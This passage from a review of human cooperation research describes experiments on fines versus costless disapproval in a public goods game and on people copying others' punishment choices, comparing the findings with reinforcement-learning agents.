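People outside the laboratory also respond to criticism and punishment. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2024) tested how long people would respond to disapproval that never had consequences. In the experiment, 224 Canadian students in 56 groups of four played 40 rounds of a public goods game, far more rounds than most experiments use.

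In some groups, players could pay to fine each other after every round, and each lab dollar spent took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings. In others, they could only send up to 10 disapproval points, which had no effect on anyone's money. The table shows how much more these groups contributed per round, out of a possible 80 lab dollars, than groups with neither option.

| Option | First seven rounds | Last seven rounds |
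|---|---|---|
| Fines | +13.1 | +31.4 |
| Disapproval points | +7.8 | −1.5 |

Only the effect of fines in later rounds was statistically significant. Contributions rose at a similar rate under both options in the early rounds. After that, they kept rising where players could fine each other and fell where they could only disapprove, even though players sent more and more disapproval. Fines initially left groups earning 19 lab dollars less per round than groups with disapproval points, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

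In one condition, players rated their disapproval but nobody else saw the ratings. Oddly, these players contributed the most at the start and kept contributing. Sparks and colleagues suspect this was chance, because it happened only in the first seven of the 14 groups.

They explain the main result by what people already know. Outside the laboratory, disapproval usually comes before something worse, such as losing a partner's trust or help, so people enter the experiment ready to heed it and then learn that they can ignore it there. Sparks and colleagues think that people probably evolved to dislike disapproval. The result fits equally well with Heyes's view that such reactions come from earlier rewards, because both accounts predict an initial response that fades.

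Learning from payoffs explains why fined players contributed, but not why others paid to fine them. Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners never took up punishment when it lowered their own reward, whereas the students did so readily. Many of the student groups needed little or no punishment in the later rounds.

### Learning how to punish by watching others

Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, studied where people get their ideas about how to punish. In an online task, 314 adults in Quebec considered 17 cases of everyday norm violations, such as swearing at a children's daycare. For each, they chose whether they would do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid them, or confront them with a derogatory remark.

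Participants then saw 22 new cases. For each one, they guessed how another person had answered and learned whether they were right. The answers were real, but the researchers had selected them so that 15 of the 22 favoured one kind of punishment. Finally, participants answered the original 17 cases again.

| Punishment that others favoured | Estimated chance of choosing it before | After |
|---|---|---|
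| Gossip | 2.55% | 5.97% |
| Avoidance | 1.24% | 2.66% |
| Confrontation | 1.00% | 1.64% |

People who had seen others gossip became 3.4 percentage points more likely to choose gossip themselves, compared with about 1 point for people who had seen the other punishments. For people who had seen avoidance or confrontation, the increase in choosing that same punishment was significantly larger than in only one of the two comparison groups. Participants had not seen anyone react to the 17 cases, so they had picked up a general way of responding. Overall, they did not judge the violations more harshly than before.

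The changes were small, the choices were hypothetical, and 293 of the 314 participants were women. Every participant saw a group that punished often, so part of the general rise in punishment could come from answering the same questions twice. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that people take up behaviour from others without being paid for it. The people in Quebec shifted towards the group's choices without the bonus that Vinitsky and colleagues' learners received.

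### What adults bring to the laboratory

That shift could come from an inherited tendency to conform, or from decades in which people who punished differently from those around them met with disapproval. Earlier training matters for human adults, as it does for a neural network first trained where copying is rewarded, but nobody has a record of the adults' training.

The black box avoids part of this problem, because people who don't know they are in a social situation have little reason to apply their norms. They behave much like self-interested learners without memory and gradually stop contributing. This supports the claim that learning from payoffs alone tends to destroy cooperation in an anonymous public goods game. In the open game, fines reversed the decline, as expected for any learner that tries to keep its money.

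The students' willingness to pay for those fines is harder to interpret. Artificial learners needed a designer to supply a reward for punishing, but the students already had motives of their own. Some may have calculated that a few early fines would earn them more over a long game, and others may have been angry at free-riders. Forty rounds are enough to observe people learning that disapproval has no consequences, but not to explain how they first came to care about it.

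Heyes proposed a test for children that changes the rewards for copying, and experimenters could adapt it for adults. Participants could watch others punish in a particular way, then lose money in every round in which they did the same. The results might still be hard to interpret, because people could need more than an afternoon to unlearn a habit formed over twenty years.
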